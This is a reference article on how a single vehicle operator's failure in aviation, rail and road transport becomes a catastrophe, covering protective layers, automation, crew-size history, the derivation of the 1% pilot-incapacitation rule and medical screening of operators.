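# Automation, single-operator failure and human oversight in safety-critical transport

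## How one operator's failure becomes a catastrophe

A single-operator failure occurs when one person in control of a vehicle fails, for any reason, to do a task on which other people's safety depends. The operator may be an airline pilot, a train or lorry driver, the officer on watch on a ship's bridge, or a supervisor who monitors driverless vehicles from a control room. Operators fall ill, doze, look away, make mistakes and, very rarely, try to cause a crash. Companies and regulators guard against these failures by screening operators, watching for signs of failure and providing a backup: a second person or a machine that can make the vehicle safe. Over the past century, machines have taken over much of the work in cockpits and cabs, and crews have shrunk.

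### Five kinds of failure

The five kinds of operator failure are sudden incapacitation, gradual impairment, inattention, error and deliberate harm. Incapacitation means the operator cannot perform the task, for example after a cardiac arrest. Impairment means reduced ability from causes such as fatigue, alcohol or illness.

In a hypothetical example, a coach is carrying 50 passengers along a motorway at 100 km/h, or about 28 metres per second, towards a queue of stationary traffic 500 metres ahead. With firm braking (a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared), the coach needs 77 metres to stop, so someone has to brake within about 15 seconds to avoid hitting the queue.

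Suppose the driver's heart stops. The driver slumps with one foot still on the accelerator, and the coach veers by one degree. It drifts sideways at half a metre per second and, with half a metre of clearance, leaves its lane after one second. Incapacitation can also be subtle, meaning the person still looks normal. The driver may sit upright with open eyes and both hands on the wheel but not respond to the brake lights ahead.

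A tired driver fails more slowly. Over an hour, the steering becomes less precise and the speed less steady, though nobody on board notices. This driver does brake, but only 60 metres from the queue, and the coach hits the last car at about 47 km/h.

A rested, healthy driver who looks down at a phone for five seconds travels 139 metres before looking up. If the glance begins 200 metres from the queue, 61 metres remain, which is again too few to stop. An alert driver can also make an error, such as misreading a lane-closure sign and steering into the lane where a road crew is working. A driver who intends harm may switch off the automatic brake, aim for a bridge pillar and hold the accelerator down.

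Sudden collapse is rare, at least in airliners. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, a study for the European Union's aviation regulator, cite a rate of fewer than one medical incapacitation per million flight hours. Yet flight crew who answered their project's survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per thousand hours. The survey did not define "subtle incapacitation", and the answers probably include exhaustion, so the two rates do not measure the same thing. The survey also misses cases that the other crew members did not notice.

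### What decides the severity

How many people a failure kills depends mostly on speed, the number of people exposed and the time left to recover. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the coach has four times as much at 100 km/h as it would at 50 km/h. Higher speed also leaves less time to recover. At 50 km/h, the driver, or a passenger who could reach the brake, would have about 35 seconds before the last safe braking point.

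European rules let one pilot fly certain small aeroplanes commercially, but airliners must have two. An airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many people, and Rutten and colleagues name the potential loss of life as a primary reason for requiring the second pilot. An accident can also kill people outside the vehicle. In July 2013, a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed in the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people, as Judge Rosenbaum (2026) recounts in a ruling for the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The engineer had parked the train and left it for the night before it ran away, so a device that checks whether the driver is awake could not have helped.

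The time available to recover from an operator's failure varies most between modes of transport and between parts of one journey. A ship making 15 knots towards rocks two nautical miles away will reach them in eight minutes, and it may need much of that time to turn or stop. An airliner cruising on autopilot can often fly for a while with nobody touching the controls, but not just after take-off or just before landing. Those phases are its critical period, when an operator's failure leaves little time to recover.

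Accident records from 1980 to 1989, which Rutten and colleagues take from official US guidance, give some idea of how much a second person helps. In charter and other on-demand flying, investigators recorded 32 pilot incapacitations and 32 deaths, with all the deaths on single-pilot flights. Scheduled airlines had 51 incapacitations in the same decade, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the aircraft were not alike and the records may miss lone pilots who fainted, woke and landed. But better aircraft alone are unlikely to explain why the airline crews recovered in all 51 cases.

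### Four layers of protection

A transport company can intervene at four stages to prevent an operator's failure from becoming a catastrophe. It can keep unfit people away from the controls, detect when an operator fails, have another person or an automatic system take over, and limit the damage if these measures come too late.

Medical examinations, rest rules and alcohol tests belong to the layer that keeps unfit people out. A doctor examining a pilot must also predict whether the pilot will stay fit until the certificate expires. To notice failure at work, a company may rely on a colleague, a camera or a vigilance device, which requires the operator to respond regularly. The version in American locomotives, the alerter, monitors the engineer's use of the controls. If it detects no activity for a set period, it sounds and flashes alarms, and if the engineer still does not respond, it applies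 the brakes. It therefore covers two layers, noticing failure and taking over. Damage limitation includes seat belts, crash barriers, lower speeds and a crew able to fight a fire or call for help.

Indiana Rail Road, a 250-mile freight railway that pioneered one-person crews in the United States, shows how a company can combine layers of protection. *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2022), a proposed rule from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, describes the company's practices. Its lone operators work set daytime schedules and average less than nine and a half hours on duty. They test the alerter before departure and call the dispatcher before entering a tunnel or any other place where they expect to lose contact. Trains run at no more than 40 mph, and the company has a procedure for when and how to search for a train that has stopped responding.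 FRA credited these limits with contributing to the railway's good safety record, but noted that no federal rule stopped the company from dropping them.

Every layer must also work fast enough that noticing the failure, taking over, and stopping or turning the vehicle together take less time than remains before impact. A vigilance device that waits 30 seconds for a response can save a train on a long empty stretch, but it would act too late on the coach, 15 seconds from its last safe braking point. Rutten and colleagues conclude that in an aircraft close to the ground, detection would have to be almost instantaneous, and the proposed body-worn sensors and cameras do not yet perform well enough.

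### Independence and common causes

Two layers of protection are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons, a property engineers call independence. *AC 25.1309-1A*, guidance issued by the US Federal Aviation Administration in 1988, describes independence as isolating systems so that the failure of one does not cause the failure of another.

The arithmetic shows how much hangs on it. Let an operator fail on one journey in 1,000, and let the backup fail on one occasion in 100 when someone needs it. (Both numbers are invented.) If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is

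1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000 journeys.

If 5% of the events that disable the operator also disable the backup, the backup's chance of failing when needed rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.06, and the chance of losing both rises to 6 in 100,000. A backup ten times as reliable would lower this only to about 5 in 100,000, because most of the risk comes from events that disable both.

A common-cause failure is a single event that defeats two layers of protection at once. Toxic fumes in a cockpit can overcome both pilots. One blown fuse can cut power to both the camera that watches a driver and the brake it should trigger. A person who misunderstands a task brings the same misunderstanding to checking it, which is why Rutten and colleagues doubt that a lone pilot's self-checks can replace a colleague's. Deliberate harm is also a common cause, because the operator may deliberately disable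 the backup, as the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 did in 2015 by locking the captain out of the cockpit.

Backups can also fail long before anyone needs them. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the 2024 successor to the 1988 guidance, defines a class of catastrophes that take two failures, either of which may have stayed hidden for more than one flight. The risk from a hidden failure depends on the exposure time, which is the interval between checks that confirm the device works. An alerter might break without any sign once in 10,000 hours of use, on average. If the driver tests it at the start of every ten-hour shift, the chance that it is broken at a given moment is about 1 in 2,000. If a technician tests it every 2,000 hours, the chance is nearly 1 in 10. Testing before each departure, as Indiana Rail Road does, achieves most of that reduction with little effort.

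### Levels of automation

Automation ranges from warning buzzers to vehicles with nobody on board. *Medical Standards for the Evolving Global Aircraft Operational Environment* (2022), a paper the United States presented to ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, describes a future mix of aircraft: present-day models, those with a monitored pilot and an automatic backup, those with an optional pilot, and those with no pilot on board. The table follows the finer scale that road engineers use and adds what happens when the operator collapses.

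| Level | What the machine does | What the operator must do | If the operator collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Sounds an alarm, for example on leaving the lane | Drive | The alarm sounds and the vehicle carries on |
| Emergency intervention | Brakes or steers for a moment to avoid a crash | Drive | The machine may prevent or soften a collision |
| Partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout | The vehicle carries on until it meets something the system cannot handle |
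| Conditional automation | Drives by itself in set conditions | Take over when the machine demands it (a takeover request) | The request goes unanswered, and the vehicle needs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop |
| Automation with its own fallback | Drives in set conditions and stops safely without help | Nothing, within those conditions | The journey continues or the vehicle stops itself |
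| No operator on board | Drives, sometimes under remote supervision | Help from a distance, if at all | The vehicle must stop itself or another supervisor must step in |

Partial automation removes the small, continuous tasks that keep a driver busy and leaves only watching, the task whose failure is hardest to see from outside. Some cars have a driver monitoring system, usually a camera with software that estimates whether the driver is attentive and fit to drive.

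Automation affects single-operator failure in three ways. First, it can rescue an operator who has failed. Some small aircraft already have a system that lands the aircraft automatically when a passenger presses a button or the system detects that the pilot is no longer flying. Second, it can make the operator a poor supervisor. Rutten and colleagues list complacency, weaker awareness of the situation and declining manual skill among the known problems, though they found little research on boredom in pilots, and all of it relied on the pilots' own ratings. Third, automation can add failures of its own. Jamming or false satellite signals can mislead an aircraft's navigation, and a system that can take control from a sick pilot needs strong protection against hijacking.

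These effects conflict. A machine that can rescue an aircraft at any moment, including during take-off and landing, must be able to fly the whole journey. The pilot then has little to do except monitor it, and may have to make a hard decision at short notice after hours of inactivity.

### How crews shrank

Airliner crews initially grew and later shrank. Until 1931 US regulators required only one pilot, and many airlines carried only one because weight was limited. That year the government began requiring a co-pilot on larger airliners. In 1933 Pan American Airways added a mechanic to make repairs at remote airfields, and this role developed into the flight engineer, who managed engines and systems in flight.

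After the Second World War, pilots argued that four-engine aircraft had become too complicated for two people. FAA World (1981), the FAA's staff magazine, gives their count of the items in the cockpit that needed attention: 188 in the two-engine DC-3, 445 in the DC-6 and 629 in the Lockheed Constellation, whose flight engineer looked after 395 of them. In 1948 regulators required a flight engineer on four-engine airliners above 80,000 pounds. The threshold had little to do with workload. It excluded the 73,000-pound DC-4, which was involved in most of the accidents that had prompted the rule. The lack of an engineer had caused none of those accidents. In 1965 the FAA began using workload instead of weight as the test, and approved the DC-9 jet for two pilots.

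Pilots' unions fought the move to two-person crews for years, partly over jobs and partly over safety. They argued, among other things, that a third person could help if a pilot fell ill. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new jets and that safety did not justify a third crew member. It noted that US airlines had flown more than four million passenger flights in 1980 without a fatal accident, 42% of them with two-person crews. One year without a fatal accident is weak evidence, and the report did not claim that smaller crews were the cause. But its conclusion held in practice, and flight engineers disappeared from new airliners.

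An Airbus training executive called the move from two pilots to one the "next logical step" (quoted in Werfelman, 2018). Manufacturers have also proposed a halfway stage, extended minimum crew operations, in which one pilot flies alone during cruise while the other rests. Past crew reductions support these changes less than they seem to, because a second pilot still sat within reach of the controls after the flight engineer left. Without that second pilot, a machine or someone on the ground has to do what colleagues did 51 times in the 1980s.

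Crews on American freight trains also shrank, from about five people in the 1960s to two by the end of the 1990s. FRA attributes the decline to four technologies. Diesel and electric locomotives needed no fireman to feed coal. Portable radios let the conductor move from the rear of the train to the front, and the brakeman's job eventually disappeared. A device on the last wagon took over monitoring brake pressure from the crew in the caboose, the van at the back. Better train control systems helped guard against the engineer's errors.

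Most trains still have two crew members, an engineer who drives and a conductor who manages the train and deals with anything unusual. In 2019 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) dropped a plan to require both, saying its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. In 2024 it reversed course and issued a rule that requires two by default but allows exceptions. The agency still had too little data to put a money value on the benefit (FRA, 2024). It pointed instead to one foreseeable accident, in which a lone engineer becomes unresponsive in a locomotive with no device that would stop the train. Railway companies challenged the rule in court, and in August 2026 Judge Rosenbaum and two other judges upheld it.

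## Calculating how much risk of incapacitation is acceptable

No doctor can promise that a pilot will stay well until the next examination, so regulators must decide how much risk to accept. The usual limit in airline flying is the 1% rule, under which a pilot whose chance of incapacitation over the coming year exceeds 1% should not fly in a two-pilot crew. In *Refreshing the "1% Rule" as the Basis for an AAM Acceptable Level*, FAA researchers Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023) trace the idea to a 1973 paper linking the risk doctors accept in pilots to the risk engineers accept in aircraft. A British workshop on aviation cardiology proposed the 1% limit in 1984. European regulators adopted it and ICAO endorsed it, but the FAA had not used it by 2023.

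The calculation behind the rule also quantifies how much safety an airline gains from a second pilot, and therefore how reliable any replacement would have to be.

### Deriving the 1% rule

ICAO derives an acceptable rate of fatal accidents from medical incapacitation in *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter of its *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine*. In the late twentieth century, several countries were approaching one fatal accident per 10 million flying hours (10⁻⁷ an hour), and some made that rate their target. They allotted a tenth of it to human failure, and a tenth of that share to medical incapacitation. Incapacitation should therefore cause no more than one fatal accident per billion hours (10⁻⁹ an hour). US airlines flew about 86 million hours in the six years from 1993 to 1998. If they kept flying that much, a rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour would mean one such accident about every 70 years.

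Three steps connect this target to the health of one pilot:

1. A year has 8,760 hours, which the workshop rounded to 10,000. Spread evenly over those hours, a risk of 1% a year comes to one incapacitation per million hours (10⁻⁶ an hour).
2. A flight lasts one hour, which was typical of European airlines in the early 1980s. The first three minutes and the last three are critical, and they make up 10% of the flight.
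3. The other pilot fails to recover the aircraft after 1 in 100 incapacitations in the critical period, and always recovers it at other times.

Multiplying the three numbers gives

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents an hour.

On these assumptions, the second pilot cuts the risk of an accident from incapacitation by a factor of 1,000. A factor of 10 comes from the long stretches of flight in which a collapse is assumed to be harmless, and a factor of 100 comes from the second pilot's skill in taking over.

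The factor of 100 is based on one simulator study. In 1984 P. J. C. Chapman, the medical director of a large British airline, reported more than 1,300 exercises in which the pilot flying became subtly incapacitated at a critical moment. *In-Flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots* (DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher, 2004) gives the counts. In 800 exercises nothing else went wrong, and observers judged that two would have ended in a crash, or 1 in 400. In the other 500 a major aircraft system also failed, and they judged that eight would have ended in a crash, or about 1 in 60.

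Chapman's crews knew that an incapacitation was coming, so the rule uses 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 400. Two crashes are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the rate in such exercises runs from about 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 110. The choice of 1 in 100 is cautious based on this study alone, provided that real crews react about as well as crews in a simulator.

### Replacing the old inputs

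An FAA order requires the agency's medical office to decide what level of safety is acceptable, and Greenhaw and Tvaryanas reworked the 1% rule as a possible basis for that decision. They wrote the calculation as

AF = (N × AC) × P + (N × AN) × (1 − P)

where

- AF is the number of accidents per flight hour,
- N is the number of incapacitations per hour,
- AC is the number of accidents per incapacitation during the critical period,
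- AN is the number of accidents per incapacitation outside the critical period, and
- P is the proportion of the flight that is critical.

Like the 1984 workshop, they set AN to zero, which removes the second half of the formula. They raised N from 10⁻⁶ to 1.17 × 10⁻⁶, mostly by using the true number of hours in a year. P fell from 0.1 to 0.03, because flights had grown to about two hours and aircraft spend only about 3% of that time below 1,500 feet, where they count the flight as critical. With AC still at 1 in 100, a pilot at the 1% limit gives

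AF = 1.17 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3.51 × 10⁻¹⁰.

One of their slides prints this result as 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. That must be a misprint, since the inputs on the same slide and a later table both give 3.51 × 10⁻¹⁰.

They considered AC the most debatable input and tried three values: the traditional 1 in 100, the simulator result of 1 in 400, and 1 in 200, which a 2004 paper had suggested as a compromise. The table gives the accidents per flight hour for each value and the corresponding risk level under the FAA's general safety policy.

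| Pilot's yearly risk | Second pilot fails 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 200 | 1 time in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.51 × 10⁻¹⁰ (medium) | 1.76 × 10⁻¹⁰ (medium) | 8.78 × 10⁻¹¹ (low) |
| 2% | 7.02 × 10⁻¹⁰ (medium) | 3.51 × 10⁻¹⁰ (medium) | 1.76 × 10⁻¹⁰ (medium) |
| 5% | 1.76 × 10⁻⁹ (high) | 8.78 × 10⁻¹⁰ (medium) | 4.39 × 10⁻¹⁰ (medium) |

The FAA may accept a medium risk without further precautions if it tracks the risk. A high risk needs precautions, and only the agency's head of aviation safety can accept it.

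Even with the most cautious value of AC, the old target of 10⁻⁹ would allow a limit of about 2.8%, so a 2% limit stays within it. Some regulators already work near 2%. Transport Canada accepts 2% a year, or 5% for a pilot who flies with a safety co-pilot. In *Medical Incapacitation*, the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand describes its approach as closer to a "2% rule". It usually gives a pilot with a risk between 1% and 2% a restricted professional certificate, for example one that excludes carrying passengers as the only pilot. An applicant with a risk above 4% to 5% is unlikely to get any certificate.

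Part of the apparent improvement comes from measuring risk per hour. A two-hour flight has one take-off and one landing, just as a one-hour flight does. Doubling the length therefore halves the risk per hour but does not change the risk per flight, or a passenger's chance of arriving safely.

### How reliable a backup must be when a pilot flies alone

ICAO warns in *Flight Crew Incapacitation* that the 1% rule cannot apply to a lone pilot in public transport, because its derivation depends on a second pilot. Some countries do apply it to private pilots, reasoning that the public demands less safety of private flying. Accident records support the distinction between flights with one pilot and flights with two. Between 1975 and March 2006, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau recorded 98 pilot incapacitations, most of them in airline operations. Ten ended in fatal accidents, all on single-pilot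 flights.

If every incapacitation of a lone pilot caused a fatal accident, the pilot would need a yearly risk of about 0.001%, or 1 in 110,000, to meet the target of 10⁻⁹, and no pilot has a risk that low. Evans and Radcliffe (2012), in *The annual incapacitation rate of commercial pilots*, note that people often propose a limit of 0.1% for single-pilot commercial flights. They found a rate of about 0.25% among British professional pilots and suggest a ceiling of 0.5%. At any of these rates, the risk of a fatal accident would exceed the airline target by a factor of a hundred or more unless something else could save the aircraft.

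The formula shows how good that backup would have to be. The calculation that follows is this reference's own. It takes the 2023 value of N, for a pilot at the 1% limit, and keeps the target of 10⁻⁹. If one pilot flies the whole way and a machine or a person on the ground provides the backup, the largest acceptable chance that the backup fails is

10⁻⁹ ÷ (1.17 × 10⁻⁶) = 0.00085, or about 1 in 1,170 incapacitations.

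This includes incapacitations close to the ground, where, under the 1% rule, a second pilot is expected to fail 1 time in 100. In the critical period, whatever replaces the second pilot would have to be almost twelve times as reliable as that pilot.

Under extended minimum crew operations, a pilot is alone only in cruise. If the critical period keeps its two-pilot values, it uses up 3.51 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the target. The remaining 6.49 × 10⁻¹⁰ has to cover the other 97% of the flight:

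AN = 6.49 × 10⁻¹⁰ ÷ (1.17 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.97) = 0.00057, or about 1 in 1,750 incapacitations.

The requirement is numerically stricter than for the whole flight because the two-pilot phases already use up a third of the acceptable risk. It may still be easier to meet, since a backup in cruise has minutes to respond instead of seconds.

The requirement depends heavily on the inputs. If each pilot's yearly risk is 2%, the backup in cruise can fail in only about 1 in 7,600 incapacitations, so doubling the medical risk makes the requirement more than four times as strict. The original derivation also includes only one of the two pilots. ICAO notes in a footnote that when two pilots at the 1% limit fly together, the chance that one of them collapses is twice as high. Counting both during take-off and landing tightens the requirement in cruise to about 1 in 3,800. The requirement is looser for longer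 flights, at about 1 in 1,250 for a ten-hour flight with the same few critical minutes, counting one pilot.

These limits apply to the whole chain of events after a collapse. Suppose sensors miss 1 incapacitation in 2,000 and the automatic system then mishandles 1 in 3,000. One or the other fails in about 1 in 1,200 incapacitations, which is barely within the limit for a pilot who flies alone throughout. In cruise, the chain also includes waking the other pilot, and EASA's *eMCO-SiPO Report on pilot incapacitation management* calls for keeping the aircraft safe until that pilot can fly it. The formula leaves out the opposite error, in which a machine takes control from a healthy pilot and causes an accident. In its 2022 paper to ICAO, the United States accepted that monitoring pilots makes the reliability of the monitoring equipment part of the medical calculation. Simons, Maher and colleagues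 (2025) argue in *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* that flying the cruise alone requires a new way of assessing medical risk.

Proving such reliability would take far more testing than Chapman did. A manufacturer would need about 3,500 realistic trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a backup fails less than once in 1,170 incapacitations, and about 5,200 to show that it fails less than once in 1,750.

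### The Canadian formula for drivers

A car or lorry rarely has anyone else who can take over. Canadian heart specialists therefore built their limit for drivers on how often a collapse at the wheel hurts other people. A task force of the Canadian Cardiovascular Society developed the "risk of harm" formula in the 1990s:

RH = TD × V × SCI × Ac

RH is the yearly risk that the driver kills or injures someone else. It is the product of the share of time spent driving (TD), a factor for the type of vehicle (V), the yearly risk of sudden cardiac incapacitation (SCI), and the chance that an incapacitation leads to a crash that causes injury or death (Ac). Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman reproduces the derivation in *The Canadian Risk of Harm Formula*, with these values:

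| Factor | Lorry driver | Private driver | Origin of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD | 0.25 | 0.04 | Average share of all hours spent at the wheel |
| V | 1 | 0.28 | Commercial drivers were in 2% of Canadian road accidents but 7.2% of fatal ones |
| SCI | 0.01 | 0.223 | Estimated for the lorry driver, then solved for the private driver |
| Ac | 0.02 | 0.02 | Fewer than 2% of reported collapses at the wheel injured or killed others |
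| RH | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | Product of the four factors |

A private driver with a 22% chance of collapsing in the next year is no more dangerous to others than a lorry driver with a 1% chance. Each poses a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year to other people. Most of the difference comes from the lorry driver's longer hours, and the rest from the heavier vehicle. A taxi driver works long hours in a light vehicle, and the same calculation limits the acceptable chance of collapse to about 3.6% a year.

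The 1 in 20,000 figure came from existing practice. Canadian guidelines had for years let lorry drivers return to work three months after a heart attack if they passed an exercise test and had no dangerous heart rhythm. Doctors could not put such a driver's yearly risk of cardiac death below 1%. The task force entered 1% into the formula, obtained 1 in 20,000 and took this as the risk that Canadians accept. But people who tolerate a guideline may not know the risk it implies. In its *Assessment of the Cardiac Patient for Fitness to Drive and Fly* (2003), the Canadian Cardiovascular Society called the standard "arbitrary" and said it was based only on what had been acceptable in the past.

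The standard is also much looser than the one for airlines. A pilot who flies 600 hours a year, the figure Chapman used, and meets the target of 10⁻⁹ an hour contributes a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.7 million. The lorry driver's risk is about 80 times as high, although it is the risk of an injury or death on the road rather than a fatal airliner accident. The formula probably understates the harm from a coach crash. It gives a coach the same vehicle factor as a lorry and counts injuries to other road users and bystanders, although most of the people at risk may be the coach's passengers.

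### Testing the assumptions

Both calculations assume that the yearly risk is spread evenly over time. But heart attacks are more common at certain times of day, and illness may also be more likely at some points in a flight than others. DeJohn and colleagues summarise a 1969 review of 17 airline pilots who died on duty between 1961 and 1968. Seven died on the ramp. Of the other ten, five died during approach or landing, a much larger share than the 3% or 10% in the formulas. If half of all incapacitations fell in the critical period, the updated formula would give about 6 × 10⁻⁹, six times the target. Ten cases are too few to establish that, and the review may have been more likely to include deaths that caused accidents. Better data on the timing of incapacitations are needed, because the assumption has a large effect on the result.

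Five of those 17 deaths led to accidents, and four of the accidents were fatal. That is far worse than 1 in 100, even allowing for missing cases. ICAO introduced compulsory incapacitation training for two-pilot crews in the 1970s, and it credits training with removing nearly all the danger when a pilot collapses physically. The factor of 100 therefore applies to two trained pilots and may not apply to a crew that stopped practising.

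Greenhaw and Tvaryanas say one of their weakest assumptions is that a pilot's collapse in cruise is harmless. This holds only if the remaining pilot can finish the flight and land alone at negligible risk, and if nothing disables both pilots. On one Boeing 727 at 33,000 feet, the flight engineer accidentally let the cabin lose pressure, and both the engineer and the captain lost consciousness before the first officer put on an oxygen mask and descended. Cruise takes up 97% of the flight in the updated formula, so even a small danger there matters. If one in 1,750 incapacitations in cruise led to a crash, those crashes would use up all of the target that remains after accounting for the critical period.

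The 1% rule also covers only total incapacitation, and partial failures may be more dangerous because colleagues notice them late. DeJohn and colleagues found 39 incapacitations and 11 impairments among US airline pilots from 1993 to 1998. Two of the impairments led to accidents, neither of them fatal, while none of the incapacitations did. In one accident, the captain's contact lenses distorted the view of the runway, and in the other, the crew was exhausted. A doctor cannot express either risk as a yearly chance of collapse. In a third case, an Airbus captain having a stroke flew the approach too fast, did not ask for the landing gear, and only nodded when the first officer asked about it. After landing, the captain twice applied take-off power on the taxiway, and the first officer had to shut down the engines.

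An older simulator study of subtle incapacitation, by Harper, Kidera and Cullen, had a much worse result than Chapman's. Crews took an average of a minute and a half to notice the problem, and a quarter of the sessions ended in a crash. Some of the pilots protested that they would never let this happen in a real aircraft, and they may have been right. With a failure rate of 1 in 4, the updated formula gives about 9 × 10⁻⁹, nine times the target. The two studies leave AC uncertain by a factor of 100, far more than the factor of 2 between a 1% rule and a 2% rule. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas proposed repeating the simulator study with the airlines, which would do more to settle the limit than refining the other inputs.

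The target of limiting incapacitation to one in a hundred fatal accidents is a convention rather than a medical or engineering requirement, and doubling that share would double the permitted risk. *USAFSAM Aeromedical Consultation Service Medical Risk Assessment and Airworthiness Matrix* (Mayes, Keirns and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier comparison with engines. Regulators accepted a failure risk of about 5.8% a year for an engine on a twin-engine aircraft, nearly six times the limit for a pilot. The comparison supports a looser medical limit, but it is only rough, because an incapacitated pilot can also interfere with the controls by slumping over them or pressing on a rudder pedal.

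### Why regulators keep a rough limit

Supporters of the 1% rule accept much of this criticism but defend the rule as fairer. Without a number, they argue, the decision depends on which doctor an applicant sees. Evans (2009), then head of ICAO's aviation medicine section, argued in *Acceptable Aeromedical Risk for Pilots* that a numerical target reduces the influence of "eminent opinion", makes decisions more consistent between specialties and over time, and lets doctors who know little about aviation contribute. A cardiologist, for example, can estimate the chance of another heart attack without judging whether the patient should fly. Pilots' unions had also accepted the approach. In its 2023 guideline, the Canadian Cardiovascular Society kept the 1 in 20,000 standard for similar reasons. It again conceded that the figure was arbitrary, but knew of no other quantified standard that anyone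 had tested or accepted.

Consistency is a good argument for having a limit but a weaker one for setting it at 1%, since a regulator could treat applicants just as consistently at 2%. Even with the same limit, doctors can reach different decisions because they disagree about an individual's risk. New Zealand's regulator addresses this by assigning each pilot the average risk of similar people unless there is strong evidence that the pilot's risk is different. This treats similar pilots alike, but it grounds some who would have stayed well.

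The US Air Force has moved to a more detailed method, a table built by Mayes and colleagues that rates each possible medical event by likelihood and severity. A brief, mild problem can therefore be acceptable at a higher yearly risk than a sudden collapse. They tested the table on 99 pilots whose cases the service had already decided under an approach based on the 1% rule. The decision was the same in 88 cases and more lenient in eight of the other 11. This agreement suggests that the earlier decisions were not badly wrong, though the reviewers worked for the same organisation and may have remembered some of the cases.

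Either method needs a believable estimate of the applicant's risk. For heart disease, doctors can draw on large studies that follow patients for years. Evans acknowledged that many other illnesses are hard to quantify, especially psychiatric ones.

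## Screening operators for sudden illness and sleep disorders

Airline pilots, and many lorry and bus drivers, need a medical certificate as well as a licence. The doctor has to judge whether the applicant can do the job now, including in emergencies, and how likely the applicant is to become incapacitated before the certificate expires. Eyesight and hearing tests help with the first judgement, but the second is a prediction, usually about someone who feels well.

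### How a doctor decides

Evans and Radcliffe, who worked in the medical department of the UK Civil Aviation Authority, describe the usual steps in screening a pilot. The pilot reports past illnesses, present symptoms and any medicines. The doctor looks for signs of physical or mental illness that the pilot has not mentioned or does not know about, and may order further tests. The doctor then estimates the pilot's risk of incapacitation and compares it with the regulator's limit, which in Britain is 1% a year for a pilot in a two-pilot crew.

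A new diagnosis adds to the risk the pilot already had. Suppose a heart condition adds half a percentage point to a pilot's annual risk. A British male pilot in his fifties has a background risk of about 0.4%, so he stays under the limit at 0.9%. For a pilot in his sixties, the background risk is about 1.2%, and the same condition raises it to 1.7%.

Besides approving or refusing a pilot outright, a regulator can let the pilot fly only with a second pilot, or issue a certificate that expires early and depends on regular tests. The FAA calls its version of this certificate a special issuance. *Incapacitation Data Registry Evolution* (Larcher and DeJohn, 2021) lists it among the possible outcomes after a pilot falls ill in flight, along with clearance to return to duty and keeping the existing certificate. Refusal is common after a serious event but not always final. Of the 39 in-flight incapacitations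 that DeJohn and colleagues studied, 16 led the FAA to deny a certificate, and it later re-certified five pilots.

Some decisions about pilots' fitness to fly rest on very little evidence. *Aeromedical decision-making for asymptomatic cerebral cavernous malformations in military pilots* describes 22 pilots with symptomless clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain, which can bleed or cause seizures. A panel of specialists disqualified six because of the risk of bleeding and five because of the risk of epilepsy, mostly according to where in the brain the cluster lay. The panel put the risk for the other 11 at roughly zero and cleared them to fly, with yearly checks. These pilots flew safely for an average of 34 months, which is only about 31 pilot-years in total. Even if each pilot's true risk were 2% a year, there would be a better than even chance of seeing no events in that time.

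### Whether the standards match the harm

Medical standards based on potential harm would be strictest for operators who could kill the most others and have the least backup. The Canadian limits on a driver's yearly chance of collapse, about 22% for a private motorist and 1% for a lorry driver, come close to this by design. An airliner carries far more people than a lorry, but the usual limit for an airline pilot is also 1% because a second pilot can take over. Pilots also have frequent examinations. In 2004, British doctors carried out 28,326 examinations on 19,934 holders of professional pilots' medical certificates, or about 1.4 each.

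The rules for American lorry, bus and train drivers fit the principle less well. *Challenges in Conducting Empirical Epidemiological Research with Truck and Bus Drivers* explains that federal rules require a medical examination for commercial drivers who cross state lines in a vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). Epilepsy can disqualify them, and drivers with high blood pressure or sleep apnoea, a disorder in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep, must be treated. In 2013 no federal rule required railways to screen passenger train engineers for sleep disorders, so the engineer of a commuter train might not face a check that the driver of a large van did.

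A train needs no steering, and on some lines automatic controls will slow it if the engineer does not. These are reasons for a lower medical standard in rail than on the road, but only where the controls exist. The standards probably differ more because separate agencies write the rules for road and rail than because of any comparison of the harm.

### What studies of pilots have found

Evans and Radcliffe tried to count every incapacitation in 2004 among British professional pilots, on duty or off. They used three sources: the notices pilots must send after an injury or an illness lasting 21 days or more, reports of in-flight incidents, and death certificates. An event counted if it would have left the pilot unable to fly for at least ten minutes. They found 36 such events and four sudden deaths among 16,145 pilots, a yearly rate of 0.25%. Half of the 36 were heart problems, strokes or other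 disorders of the circulation.

The rate rose with age. The table covers men only, because there were too few women to analyse.

| Age | Male pilots | Incapacitations | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1,788 | 2 | 0.11% |
| 30–39 | 5,158 | 6 | 0.12% |
| 40–49 | 4,835 | 11 | 0.23% |
| 50–59 | 3,123 | 13 | 0.42% |
| 60–69 | 581 | 7 | 1.20% |

Men in their sixties had about five times the risk of men in their forties. But the oldest group had only seven events, so the true ratio could plausibly be from two to fourteen. The 0.25% figure is a minimum, because a pilot who fainted at home and recovered within a week would not appear in any of the three sources.

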